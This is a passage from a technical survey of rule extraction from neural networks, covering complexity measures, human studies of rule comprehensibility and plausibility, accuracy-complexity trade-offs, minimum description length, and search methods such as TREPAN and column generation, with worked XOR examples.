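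Average clause length can mislead because it can fall while the formula grows. For example, adding a redundant clause with one literal to the set with long rules would reduce its average from 5.0 to 4.5. The average should therefore be reported with the number of clauses. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a paper on learning logical formulas with neural networks, reports both. On the "adult" dataset, its method produces 17.3 clauses with an average of 3.4 literals, while an existing method, CRS, produces 10.8 clauses with an average of 2.4. Multiplying the two numbers gives a total of about 59 literals for the paper's method and 26 for CRS.

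### A mismatch in published counts

The NeuroLogic paper's column of average clause lengths appears to give totals for the older methods. On XOR, for example, it lists 263 for ECLAIRE and 6.8 for NeuroLogic.

Geng and colleagues noticed that the papers on ECLAIRE and CGXplain give different values for these lengths. In an appendix, they suggest that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues underestimated the average, and say that they calculated it as the CGXplain paper does. However, Hemker and colleagues define complexity as the sum of the terms in all the rules, so the two papers measured different things and could both be right.

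On at least two of the datasets, NeuroLogic's figures cannot be total numbers of literals, because each clause needs at least one literal. On XOR the figure is 6.8 for about 11 clauses, and on MB-HIST it is 2.7 for nearly four. If all of NeuroLogic's figures are averages per clause, multiplying them by the number of clauses gives totals that can be compared with those of the other methods. CGXplain has two versions, one of which uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

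| Dataset | NeuroLogic (estimated) | CGXplain, inputs and outputs only | CGXplain, with hidden layers | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 73 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 263 |
| MAGIC | 22 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 1,513.4 |
| MB-ER | 21.5 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 137.6 |
| MB-HIST | 10 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 74.7 |

By this count, NeuroLogic's formula is about seven times as long as CGXplain's on XOR and about a third as long on MB-HIST. On MB-ER, it is about as long as the formula from the CGXplain version with hidden layers. The NeuroLogic totals are inferred by multiplying two published averages, and the product can differ somewhat from the true average total. Only a large difference would reverse the order on XOR or MB-HIST.

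Another problem is that the MAGIC row probably contains a copying error. Hemker and colleagues give the same total of 11.6 terms for both versions of CGXplain, although the version with hidden layers has 7.4 rules and the simpler one has 5.0. The version with hidden layers starts from the simpler version's rules and only adds more, each with at least one term, so its total should be at least 14. NeuroLogic's disadvantage on this dataset may therefore be smaller than it looks.

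### Are smaller formulas easier to use?

All these measures estimate how much effort a formula takes to read, which researchers have tested directly only a few times. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, gave people problems to solve using decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. People who used tables were more accurate, faster and more confident, and they found tables the easiest to use. The layout of a formula therefore matters as well as its logic. However, a full table doubles in size with each new condition and soon becomes too large to print.

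According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the same study found that larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, though the relationship was weaker in some parts. They add that it is unclear whether the participants knew anything about the models' subjects, which could have affected the result.

Lage and colleagues tested separately how different kinds of complexity affect people's ability to use rules. They asked people to apply sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to give the model's recommendation, judge whether a given recommendation was right, or say whether changing one input would make a difference. The researchers varied the number of lines between 2 and 10, and the number of items in each line's recommendation between 2 and 5. In separate experiments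 they varied how often the relevant inputs appeared in the rules and how many intermediate concepts the rules used. An intermediate concept is a combination of inputs, named or unnamed, that can recur in several rules.

| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer, medical version | Extra time per answer, food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in the recommendations | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
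| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately by name | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant inputs | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

An intermediate concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. People were also slower when the rules defined each concept once under a name than when the rules spelled it out wherever it was needed. The researchers had expected the opposite. Formulas such as the one for parity with nine intermediate results are therefore probably harder to understand than one would expect from, in that case, its 36 literals. A penalty on size could account for this by adding more for a new concept than for a new rule.

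The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of length was clear in only one of the two versions, but the paper is inconsistent about which. It is the food version in the text, but in the table only the medical version's figures meet the paper's own criterion for significance. The same reversal occurs in a result about how difficult people found named concepts, so the two labels were probably swapped somewhere.

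None of the kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think that participants therefore responded to any difficulty by taking longer rather than making more mistakes. The participants were also unusually capable. The analysis includes only 367 of the 900 people recruited online, and nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. The experiment did not vary the number of literals in a rule's conditions, so it cannot show whether ten short clauses are easier to use than five long ones.

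### Are smaller formulas more believable?

People may find a rule easy to apply and still not accept it as an explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues call this acceptance *plausibility* and tested whether it depends on a rule's length. They showed people 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings or mushrooms, and asked which rule in a pair they found more plausible. The rules in each pair usually differed in length but applied to about the same number of examples. The analysis used 1,002 judgments from 258 people.

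The results are correlations from −1 to 1, where a positive value means that people preferred longer rules. The correlation was close to zero for traffic accidents (0.05) and films (−0.01), but positive for cities (0.20) and mushrooms (0.37). People did not clearly prefer shorter rules in any of the four.

One possible reason is that some people misread "and". A guest list of "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, so a rule with an extra "and" may seem to cover more cases when it covers fewer. The researchers repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms with a test of whether participants understood the logical meaning of "and". The share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The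 mushroom result is based on only ten pairs of rules, so it could partly reflect those particular rules.

Fürnkranz and colleagues summarise earlier studies suggesting that familiarity with the subject also matters. In an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson with 100 students, participants found larger models easier to understand on a dataset about employment, but preferred smaller models on one about contact lenses, a subject they were expected to know less about. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that showed the weight of every factor.

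A preference for longer rules is a guide to what people want from rule extraction, but it is also a risk. If a network recognised poisonous mushrooms only by their smell, a rule listing five features of the gills, ring and stalk could still match its classification of every mushroom in the data. Some readers might find that rule more convincing than "the odour is foul", even though the network used none of those five features.

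## Weighing errors against complexity

A measure of size alone cannot settle how many extra conditions a small gain in fidelity is worth. Most methods settle this with a single number, the *trade-off weight* λ. Among all the formulas a method allows, they look for the one that minimises

error + λ × complexity

The objective to be minimized is the formula's error plus λ times its complexity. The error is the share of examples on which the formula gives the wrong output, and the complexity is a measure of size such as the number of literals. With λ = 0.01, an extra literal improves the objective only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. At λ = 0, size doesn't matter. If λ is large enough, the best formula is a constant, which gives every example the same output. Geng and colleagues write their objective for describing hidden units in this form.

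### What counts as an error

Researchers can count errors against the true labels, the network's outputs or the state of one hidden unit. For the network that wrongly sets the threshold for the first XOR input at 0.6, fitting a formula to the true labels gives a threshold of 0.5, while fitting it to the network's outputs gives 0.6. Both formulas have four literals, so both get the same complexity penalty.

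A formula fitted to a hidden unit describes one step of the network's computation. The formula's errors may be harmless if later units hardly use that unit's output, or serious if they depend on its output for exactly the examples the formula gets wrong.

In practice, true labels and network outputs can lead to nearly the same rules. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary messages, and then extracted rules from them. They translated each model's hidden activations into words from its vocabulary. An atom is true if a particular word, such as "cash", is among the top three translations at any point in the text. Each rule is a weighted sum of 16 atoms.

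Rules fitted to the classifiers' outputs agreed with the classifiers on 88.8% of new texts, averaged over six tasks. Agreement was 88.7% after the weights were refitted to the true labels. On 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the original rules reproduced 66.2% of the mistakes and the refitted rules 63.7%, a difference of about seven texts. However, Gao and colleagues used the classifiers' outputs to choose the atoms in both cases, so their comparison covers only how the weights were fitted.

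A given λ favours simple formulas more strongly when the classes are unbalanced, because a constant formula then has a low error. In the MB-HIST data, 8.7% of tumours are of the rarer type, so a constant formula has an error of 0.087. With λ = 0.03, a perfect formula with four literals would have a complexity penalty of 0.12, making its total worse than the constant's. On XOR, the constant has an error of 0.5, so a perfect formula with four literals would have the better total.

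One remedy is to average the error rates of the two classes, as the purity measure in effect does. A constant formula then always scores 0.5, and misclassifying a tumour from the rarer class counts about ten times as much as misclassifying one from the other. The same problem arises with hidden units that are active on only a few examples. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, mention weighting the two kinds of error differently for this reason but do not try it.

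### The trade-off on XOR

If p stands for "x₁ > 0.5" and q for "x₂ > 0.5", the full XOR formula has four literals and makes no errors. One of its clauses, "p and not q", misses half of the true cases, or a quarter of all points. Formulas with one literal do no better than a constant, and a third literal brings no improvement over the best formula with two. The table lists the total loss at three values of λ.

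| Formula | Literals | Error | Loss at λ = 0.05 | Loss at λ = 0.125 | Loss at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p and not q | 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| (p and not q) or (q and not p) | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The full formula scores best when the penalty is below 0.125, and the constant scores best when it is above. At exactly 0.125 all three formulas tie, so the two-literal formula never scores best on its own. Yet no other formula is more accurate without being longer, or shorter without being less accurate. Formulas with this property make up the *Pareto front*. On a plot of error against size, the three formulas lie on a straight line, and a penalty can single out only formulas at corners where the front bends towards the origin.

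The result depends on how size is measured. If size means the depth of a decision tree, the constant has size 0 and the other two formulas have size 2. The two-literal formula is then no longer on the Pareto front, because the full formula is more accurate at the same depth. The choice switches from the full formula to the constant at λ = 0.25.

Counting leaves gives yet another result. The trees have 1, 3 and 4 leaves, so the middle one is on the front again. But it beats the full tree only if λ is above 0.25 and the constant only if λ is below 0.125, so no value of λ makes it the best choice, even in a tie.

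### Penalties and size limits

Instead of penalising complexity, one can fix a limit and minimise the error among formulas with at most, say, two literals. This method can reach every point on the Pareto front, including the two-literal XOR formula. However, shorter formulas have no advantage within the limit. With a limit of ten literals and a few mislabelled examples, the best formula may use six extra literals to correct three errors.

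Dash and colleagues prefer a limit because it gives better control over the size of the result. They count each clause as one plus its number of conditions, so an XOR clause counts as 3. Their loss counts a wrongly accepted example once for every clause it satisfies, since a user would have to remove all those clauses to correct the error.

A limit on complexity still implies a trade-off weight. If the method could include fractions of clauses, this weight would be the reduction in loss from raising the limit by one unit. On XOR, each clause adds 3 units of complexity and corrects a quarter of the examples, so the weight is 1/12 of the examples per unit for any limit below 6. Above 6 it is zero, because the formula is already perfect. Dash and colleagues write this weight as λ and use it to decide whether a new clause is worth its size.

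### An early measurement

Odense and d'Avila Garcez measured the trade-off inside neural networks by extracting M-of-N rules from the same units at many values of λ, which they write as β. Each rule describes one unit in terms of the units that feed into it.

Once the thresholds are set, the method negates the atoms of inputs with negative weights and sorts the literals by the absolute value of their weights. For every N, it takes the first N literals and tries every possible M. It also tries the two constant rules, and keeps whichever rule has the lowest loss. For a unit with 25 inputs, it tries 327 rules, compared with about 419 million if the rules could use any subset of the literals. Since the order is fixed in advance, a computer can also test many rules at once.

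Odense (2019) proved in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* that the sorted search finds the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are true-or-false and every combination is equally likely. The proof doesn't apply when inputs are correlated, as real inputs often are. If two inputs with large weights nearly always agree, the second adds little, and an input with a smaller weight might be more useful.

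The best M-of-N rule may not match the unit exactly. For Craven's five-input network, the closest one is "at least 3 of (x₁, x₂, x₃, not x₅)", which is wrong on 2 of the 32 possible inputs. No value of β can remove those errors, because the method searches only M-of-N rules and the exact formula is not one of them.

The complexity of a rule for a unit with n inputs is

log(M × C(N, M)) / log(K × C(n, K)), where K is (n + 1)/2, rounded up

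The product M × C(N, M) is the number of literals in the rule's shortest DNF. The denominator is the logarithm of the product's largest possible value, so the complexity lies between 0 and 1. A rule with a single literal has a complexity of 0, the same as a constant.

Because the complexity measure is logarithmic, β penalizes each doubling of a formula's length equally, so going from 12 to 24 literals adds the same penalty as going from 3,000 to 6,000. The penalty also depends on the number of inputs. A doubling adds 0.038 to the complexity for a unit with 25 inputs, but only 0.008 for one with 128. Odense notes that dividing by the maximum only rescales β, which is true for a single unit, but when layers differ in width, the same β can penalize a doubling several times less in the wider layer.

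### Three rules for one unit

One worked example in the paper is unit 96 of the clothing network, whose input is a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The thesis has a similar example for unit 335. The errors below are from these two works, while the complexities for unit 96 and all the ranges of β follow from the formula.

| Unit | Rule | Error | Complexity | Best when β is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 5-of-13 | 0.025 | 0.49 | below 0.05 |
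| 96 | 3-of-4 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| 96 | 1-of-1 | 0.13 | 0 | above 0.63 |
| 335 | 3-of-6 | 0.061 | 0.23 | below 0.18 |
| 335 | 2-of-4 | 0.077 | 0.14 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| 335 | 2-of-3 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 2.3 |
| 335 | 1-of-1 | 0.330 | 0 | above 2.3 |

For unit 96, a mild complexity penalty replaces a rule equivalent to a 6,435-literal DNF with a 3-of-4 rule, which is equivalent to a 12-literal DNF, and adds less than two percentage points of error. The 3-of-4 rule is the best choice over a wide range of β, so its selection hardly depends on the exact value of β.

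The paper gives the errors for unit 96 as percentages (0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%), but they are almost certainly fractions. Odense and d'Avila Garcez evaluated the clothing network on 1,000 pictures, so a single error is 0.1%. The thesis gives the errors for unit 335 as fractions and converts the first, 0.061, to an accuracy of 93.9%. The paper makes the same mistake for the last layer of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The text gives the layer's error as "0.013%", but the table gives its accuracy as 98.7%, which is an error of 0.013.

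### Results by layer

The main experiment used three networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, then a layer of 128 units and a softmax layer, which turns its totals into a probability for each digit. The first network uses the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative totals with zero. The second uses tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, in its convolutional layers. The third uses ReLU, but its first three layers were trained as an *autoencoder*, to reconstruct the images, before the softmax layer was trained to classify the digits.

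Odense and d'Avila Garcez always took a rule's inputs from the network itself, so errors in one layer could not spread to the next. In the first two networks, only the softmax layer had rules that were both short and accurate. The 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe, perhaps because many of its inputs have small individual effects that add up to a large one. For the same error, the tanh network had simpler rules than the ReLU network. Tanh units level off, which may leave fewer inputs that matter only slightly.

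The autoencoder partly reversed this pattern. Rules for its 128-unit layer were better than in the other networks, but its softmax layer had no accurate rules at any complexity. The paper's abstract contradicts these results by listing autoencoders among the networks whose softmax layer is easy to explain. The thesis again reports no accurate rules for the autoencoder's softmax layer.

The other final layers did well. The next table shows the average fidelity and complexity for six networks, including three small ones that appear only in the thesis.

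| Data | Fidelity at β = 0 | Complexity at β = 0 | Fidelity at β = 0.1 | Complexity at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti (faces) | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| MNIST (digits) | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| Car evaluation | 99.9% | 0.18 | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| DNA promoter | 99.1% | 0.9 | 96.4% | 0.06 |
| E. coli | 96.8% | 0.145 | 96.5% | 0.06 |

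On MNIST, the average complexity falls from about that of a 45-of-90 rule to about that of a 3-of-9 rule, but fidelity falls by less than one point. The final layer evidently needs only a few of its 128 inputs for most decisions.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because each rule describes only one output unit. With ten digits, each unit is the network's answer for about one picture in ten, so a rule that always returned false would be right about 90% of the time. With the 40 people in the Olivetti data, it would be right about 97.5% of the time. Errors in different rules can also add up. If each of the ten digit rules is wrong on 1.3% of pictures, as many as 13% of pictures could have at least one rule wrong. Odense acknowledges that a set of accurate rules can have low fidelity as a whole.

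### Whether the search or the network is to blame

The poor results in the inner layers could come from the search, which tries only a small fraction of possible rules. To check this, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared the search with CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists within given limits. CORELS was too slow for the large networks, so they used three small ones.

| Layer | CORELS: fidelity (complexity) | M-of-N search: fidelity (complexity) |
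|---|---|---|
| Cars, layer 1, longer rules | 93.4% (0.124) | 90.3% (0.131) |
| Cars, layer 1, shorter rules | 87.3% (0.04) | 85.4% (0.031) |
| Cars, layer 2, longer rules | 99.42% (0.079) | 98.6% (0.069) |
| Cars, layer 2, shorter rules | 99.05% (0.053) | 98.4% (0.057) |
| E. coli, longer rules | 92.6% (0.287) | 90.2% (0.189) |
| E. coli, shorter rules | 91.6% (0.165) | 89.4% (0.132) |

On the third network, trained on DNA sequences, CORELS ran out of memory, while the M-of-N search reached 89% in 700 seconds. Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe their rules as only marginally worse than the optimal ones. That is fair if the difference is measured in percentage points, but on the first layer of the car network the M-of-N rule makes nearly 50% more errors than a slightly simpler CORELS rule.

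The comparison therefore supports the search on small networks, but provides little evidence about a layer with hundreds of inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez call their evidence against rules for inner layers tentative and accept that a more thorough search might find better rules.

### Newer measurements

Later studies have measured how well rules about one layer predict the network's final answer, which is easier than describing every unit in a layer. Geng and colleagues extracted a separate rule set from each of the six layers of the transformer that sorts Twitter posts by emotion.

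| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Clauses for all four emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.70% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.84% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.92% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.89% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 |

The network itself has an accuracy of 80.59%. The rules become both shorter and more accurate towards the output, so the last layer has a better trade-off than the layers before it. This agrees with the good results for final layers in the earlier study.

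Gao and colleagues found that a middle layer can also be enough. On three of their tasks, rules based only on layer 14 of a model with layers 0 to 23 agreed with the classifier on 83% to 89% of new texts. Using layers 14 to 23 improved this by at most 1.8 points. Reading the label directly from the end of the prompt at layer 14 gave only 55% to 60% agreement. Much of the information behind the decision is therefore available in a few atoms before the label can be read reliably from the model. A few atoms may predict the answer well without describing how the model computes the rest of the layer, so this finding is consistent with the poor results for inner units.

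### Errors and literals in bits

The *minimum description length* principle gives λ a meaning that does not depend on taste. *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) traces the principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. The principle selects the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data given the model, so errors and literals are both measured in bits. For the XOR data, suppose that each literal names one of ten inputs, one of 100 thresholds and a direction. Choosing among these 2,000 possibilities takes about 11 bits, and one more bit marks whether the clause ends, so a formula with four literals takes 48 bits. If the formula is wrong on a share e of n labels, describing the labels takes about n × H(e) more bits, where H is the entropy from earlier.

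| Formula | Total bits, 1,000 examples | Total bits, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always false | 1,000 | 40 |
| p and not q | 835 | 56 |
| Full XOR formula | 48 | 48 |

With 1,000 examples, the full formula gives by far the shortest description of the labels. With 40, that description is longer than a list of the labels, so the data do not yet justify the formula.

When errors are rare, correcting one takes about 10 bits, enough to identify it among 1,000 examples. A 12-bit literal is then worth including if it corrects at least two errors, and λ is 12/(10 × 1,000), or 0.0012. With more examples λ becomes smaller, because the formula takes the same number of bits while the number of errors grows. *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity* makes this point about the size of the training set. In its test on neural networks, minimizing description length gave seven hidden units, one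 away from the number that worked best in experiments.

The loss used to train most networks already fits this scheme. According to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), the standard cross-entropy loss is the length of the data given the model, so adding the length of the model gives a penalised objective. The paper also notes that a network with few weights is not necessarily simple, since a single weight could in principle store a whole body of text in its digits. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, a count of literals leaves out the information held in a threshold with many decimal places.

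Odense calls the length of a rule's DNF its minimum description length, but does not measure errors in bits, so β remains a free choice. Fischer and colleagues measure both rule length and errors in bits. Their method, ExplaiNN, finds rules between layers, such as "when at least k of these neurons are active, those neurons usually are too", and uses the total number of bits to choose both the rules and k. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) covers several other methods that choose rule sets or rule lists in this way.

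The principle gives the rule set size that the data justify, which may be too large for people to read. For example, ExplaiNN produced between a few hundred and 3,000 rules for image networks. Anyone who needs a one-page summary still has to set a stricter penalty on complexity.

### Choosing λ in practice

A common way to choose λ is *validation*, which means fitting formulas at several values of λ and keeping the one with the lowest error on examples held back from the fitting. In cross-validation, each part of the data is held back in turn. When Dash and colleagues used cross-validation to get the most accurate rules, the results were as accurate as those of learners designed purely for accuracy, and the rules were sometimes much simpler. If the aim is to describe a network, the held-back examples should be labelled with the network's outputs instead of the true labels.

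Another method is to look for a bend in the curve of error against complexity. For unit 335, going from one literal to a 2-of-3 rule cuts the error by 23 points, but going from there to 2-of-4 cuts it by only 2.3, so the 2-of-3 rule is a natural choice. The curve for XOR has no bend, because every two literals added remove the same amount of error. Odense points out that a nearly straight curve leaves no obvious place to stop, and that even a clear bend may occur at a rule too complex to read.

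The third option is to limit complexity to what people can read. Gao and colleagues also fitted formulas of at most five literals, using *and*, *or* and *not*. These formulas' fidelity averaged 86.0% over the six two-class tasks, compared with 88.8% for the weighted sums of 16 atoms. The loss was small for spam (98.0% against 98.3%) but larger for sarcasm (69.3% against 75.0%).

Comparing methods at a single setting can be misleading. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) compares whole curves of accuracy against complexity for its method, DR-Net, and three others, including the one by Dash and colleagues. DR-Net was clearly the most accurate on three of four datasets, but only when its rules exceeded a certain size. A comparison limited to very short rules could have ranked another method first.

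Another approach is to set a maximum error and find the smallest rule that stays within it. Allowing up to 10% disagreement with the classifier, Gao and colleagues showed that one atom was enough for spam, two for toxic comments and three for formal language. These figures are for the texts they used to build the rules. The best pair of atoms for toxic comments agreed with the classifier on 90.5% of those texts but only 86.3% of new ones.

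### Why a penalty can improve accuracy

That drop is an example of *overfitting*, where a formula fits chance patterns in its training examples. A penalty can prevent this. Suppose that 5% of the 1,000 labels in the XOR data, or 50 labels, are wrong at random. The correct formula then has an error of 0.05, and its four literals reduce the error by 0.45, or about 0.11 each.

A longer formula could remove the remaining errors. Two conditions on one input, such as "x₇ > 0.4131 and not x₇ > 0.4140", are usually enough to isolate a single point and reverse its label. But each such pair corrects only 0.1% of the examples, which reduces the error by 0.0005 per literal. This is less than the penalty of λ = 0.01 per literal, so the search rejects these pairs and keeps the four useful literals.

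Without a penalty for complexity, about 100 extra literals reduce the error on the original points to zero. If each exception extends halfway to the neighbouring points, the 50 exceptions together cover about 5% of new points. The longer formula misclassifies nearly all of these, so its error on new data with the same share of wrong labels is about 9.5%, compared with 5% for the short formula.

Geng and colleagues saw a similar effect on real data. In layers 1 and 2 of their transformer, using more than about five atoms per emotion made the rules less accurate, because the additional atoms were mostly noise. In the last two layers, the additional atoms made little difference to accuracy.

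A complexity penalty is harder to justify when the goal is fidelity to the network. The network's outputs contain no random labelling errors, and we can generate as many as we need, so there are fewer chance patterns to fit. Small exceptions may therefore be real features of the network. If the network gives an unusual answer on 0.5% of inputs, and describing that exception takes two literals, the extracted rule will omit it whenever λ is above 0.0025.

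## Searching for the best formula

Finding the formula with the lowest loss is difficult because there are usually far too many formulas to try. If each of the ten inputs in the XOR data has nine possible thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, there are 90 atoms, or 180 literals including negations. These form 16,110 clauses with two literals, and about 130 million formulas that join two such clauses with "or". A computer can try all of these, and the right formula is among them. But there are about 457 billion formulas with two clauses of three literals, and about 3.5 × 10²² with four such clauses.

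### Why the smallest formula is hard to find

There is probably no fast method that always finds the smallest formula, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the smallest formula is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, including many kinds of scheduling and packing.

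*Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) proved that building the best decision tree for a set of examples is NP-hard when a test can involve more than one input. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) showed that the difficulty remains even when the learner can request a label for any input instead of relying on a fixed dataset, as is possible when extracting rules from a network.

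The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, which is to find the smallest set of points that touches every line in a drawing of n points and m lines, where each line joins two points. It turns the drawing into a function with one true-or-false input per point. The function is true when exactly two inputs are true and a line joins those two points. If k points can touch every line, some tree of size at most k + m + mn computes the function. If at least k′ points are needed, every such tree has a size of at least k′ + m. Because of the mn term, the possible sizes in these two cases can overlap, so the proof adds ℓ further groups of inputs, which multiplies every term except mn by ℓ + 1. For a large enough ℓ, the size of the smallest tree shows whether a small set of points exists.

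The result holds even if the tree is allowed to be wrong on a small fixed share of inputs. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest is also hard. However, these proofs rely on specially chosen distributions of inputs. Koch and colleagues note that a 2022 algorithm that uses queries takes almost polynomial time when every combination of inputs is equally likely. Real networks may therefore be easier to describe than those in the worst case.

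The smallest DNF is also hard to find. William Masek proved in 1979 that the problem is NP-complete even when the complete truth table is given, but he never published the proof. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues later gave a much simpler proof in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*. Feldman proved in *Hardness of Approximate Two-level Logic Minimization and PAC Learning with Membership Queries* (2005) that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a DNF within a factor of d^γ of the smallest, where d is the number of atoms and γ is some positive constant. Pitt and Valiant showed in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that, with only examples to learn from, even an "or" of just two clauses is hard to learn if the number of inputs can grow without limit.

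A common shortcut is to list the clauses that cover no false cases but would cover some if any literal were removed, then keep adding whichever clause covers the most remaining true cases. According to Feldman, the resulting DNF for d atoms has at most about ln(2ᵈ) times as many clauses as necessary, or about seven times as many for ten atoms. Allender and colleagues constructed functions for which the shortcut produces more clauses than necessary by a factor that grows in proportion to d.

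### Growing a tree one test at a time

Most decision-tree programs are *greedy*. They choose the test that best separates the classes, divide the examples by its result, and repeat this in each branch without reconsidering earlier tests.

Choosing each test by its information gain fails on XOR at the first step. Half of the points with x₁ above 0.5 are true, and so are half of the points below it. The same holds for any other threshold and for the other input, so every first test has an information gain of zero, apart from chance differences in the sample. Yet after a split at x₁ = 0.5, the test "x₂ > 0.5" separates each branch perfectly, so a tree of depth two is enough.

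Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw this failure with the tree learner C5.0, which found no rules in the network's outputs on XOR. It also found none when they trained it on the true labels, and its accuracy was 52.6%, the share of the more common class.

Looking two tests ahead would solve the problem. With 1,000 examples and ten inputs, there are 10,000 possible first tests and about 10,000 second tests to try after each, so the search would have to evaluate about 100 million combinations. Each further step multiplies the work by roughly 10,000.

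XOR is an extreme case, and greedy trees do much better when single inputs carry some information. On MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset with 130,065 examples, C5.0 trained on the network's outputs reached 94.1% fidelity with 151 rules in 87 seconds. ECLAIRE reached 94.6%, but it produced 1,485 rules and took 49 minutes. On a 26-class task of recognising printed letters, fidelity was 60.3% for C5.0 and 55.7% for ECLAIRE.

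### TREPAN and fresh examples

Greedy trees also run short of data. If each test splits the examples in half, a tree that starts with 1,000 has only about eight left in a branch after seven tests, too few to choose a good threshold. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, avoids this by generating more examples. For each branch, it uses a model of how the training inputs are distributed to draw new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to it, then labels them with the network. It can therefore choose a deep test using as many examples as it used for the first.

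At each step, TREPAN expands the branch with the most room for improvement, judged by how many inputs reach it and how often its current label disagrees with the network. A user who stops the growth early therefore gets a small tree that has already dealt with the largest disagreements. The tests can be M-of-N rules, which keep the tree shorter when the network's output depends on how many conditions hold.

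Craven's favourable results for TREPAN, described earlier, came from networks that were tiny by current standards, but TREPAN's use of new examples is still relevant because it needs only the network's outputs.

More examples would not fix the failure on XOR, though, because even with unlimited data every single-input test at the root would have a gain of exactly zero. The M-of-N test "at least 1 of (x₁ > 0.5, x₂ > 0.5)" would gain 0.31 bits, but a search that extends the best single atom would find it only if it happened to start from one of the two relevant inputs.

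### Column generation

Dash and colleagues search for whole clauses instead of single tests. Their *master problem* has a yes-or-no variable for every possible clause, indicating whether the formula includes it. They minimise their loss, which counts a wrongly accepted example once for every clause it satisfies, while keeping the total number of clauses and conditions within a limit C.

With 180 literals there are about 10⁵⁴ possible clauses, so nobody can write the master problem out in full. *Column generation* starts with a few clauses and adds others only when they would help:

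1. Solve the master problem for the current clauses, allowing fractions of clauses. This turns it into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.
2. Read off a price for each true example, which is how much the loss would fall if the formula no longer had to cover that example. The solution also gives a price λ for each unit of size.
3. Solve the *pricing problem*, which looks for the clause with the lowest score, where

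   score = false examples covered − total price of true examples covered + λ × (1 + number of conditions)

4. If the score is negative, add the clause and return to step 1. Otherwise, no missing clause can improve the fractional solution.
5. Choose the best combination of whole clauses from those collected.

Suppose there are 100 XOR points, with 25 in each quarter of the square, and the size limit is C = 6. As before, p stands for "x₁ > 0.5" and q for "x₂ > 0.5". With no clauses, the formula misses all 50 true points, so the loss is 50. Each true point has a dual value of 1, and λ is 0 because the formula is well within the size limit. The clause "p" covers 25 true points and 25 false ones, so it scores 0. The clause "p and not q" covers 25 true points and no false ones, so it scores −25. Column generation succeeds where a greedy tree fails because solving the pricing problem finds this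 clause even though neither of its literals is useful alone. The next round adds "q and not p", which reduces the loss to 0, so the formula must be optimal.

The two clauses have a combined size of 6, so they do not both fit within the limit C = 5. The fractional solution uses one whole clause and two-thirds of the other, for a loss of about 8.3. A real formula's loss is a whole number, so no formula within the limit can have a loss below 9. The best real formula has a loss of 25. The difference of 16 between the best formula found and the lower bound is the *optimality gap*. The formula is optimal here, but column generation alone cannot prove it. That requires *branch-and-price*, which repeats the procedure on many restricted versions of the problem and is much slower.

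If the search stops early, there is still a bound. Every clause has a size of at least 2, so at most C/2 more clauses can fit, and none can improve the loss by more than the best score found. If the pricing problem has been solved exactly, this gives

lower bound = current fractional loss + (C/2) × lowest score

rounded up. After the first pricing step above, with C = 6, the bound is 50 − 3 × 25 = −25. That is useless, since a loss can't be negative, but the bound becomes tighter as the scores approach zero.

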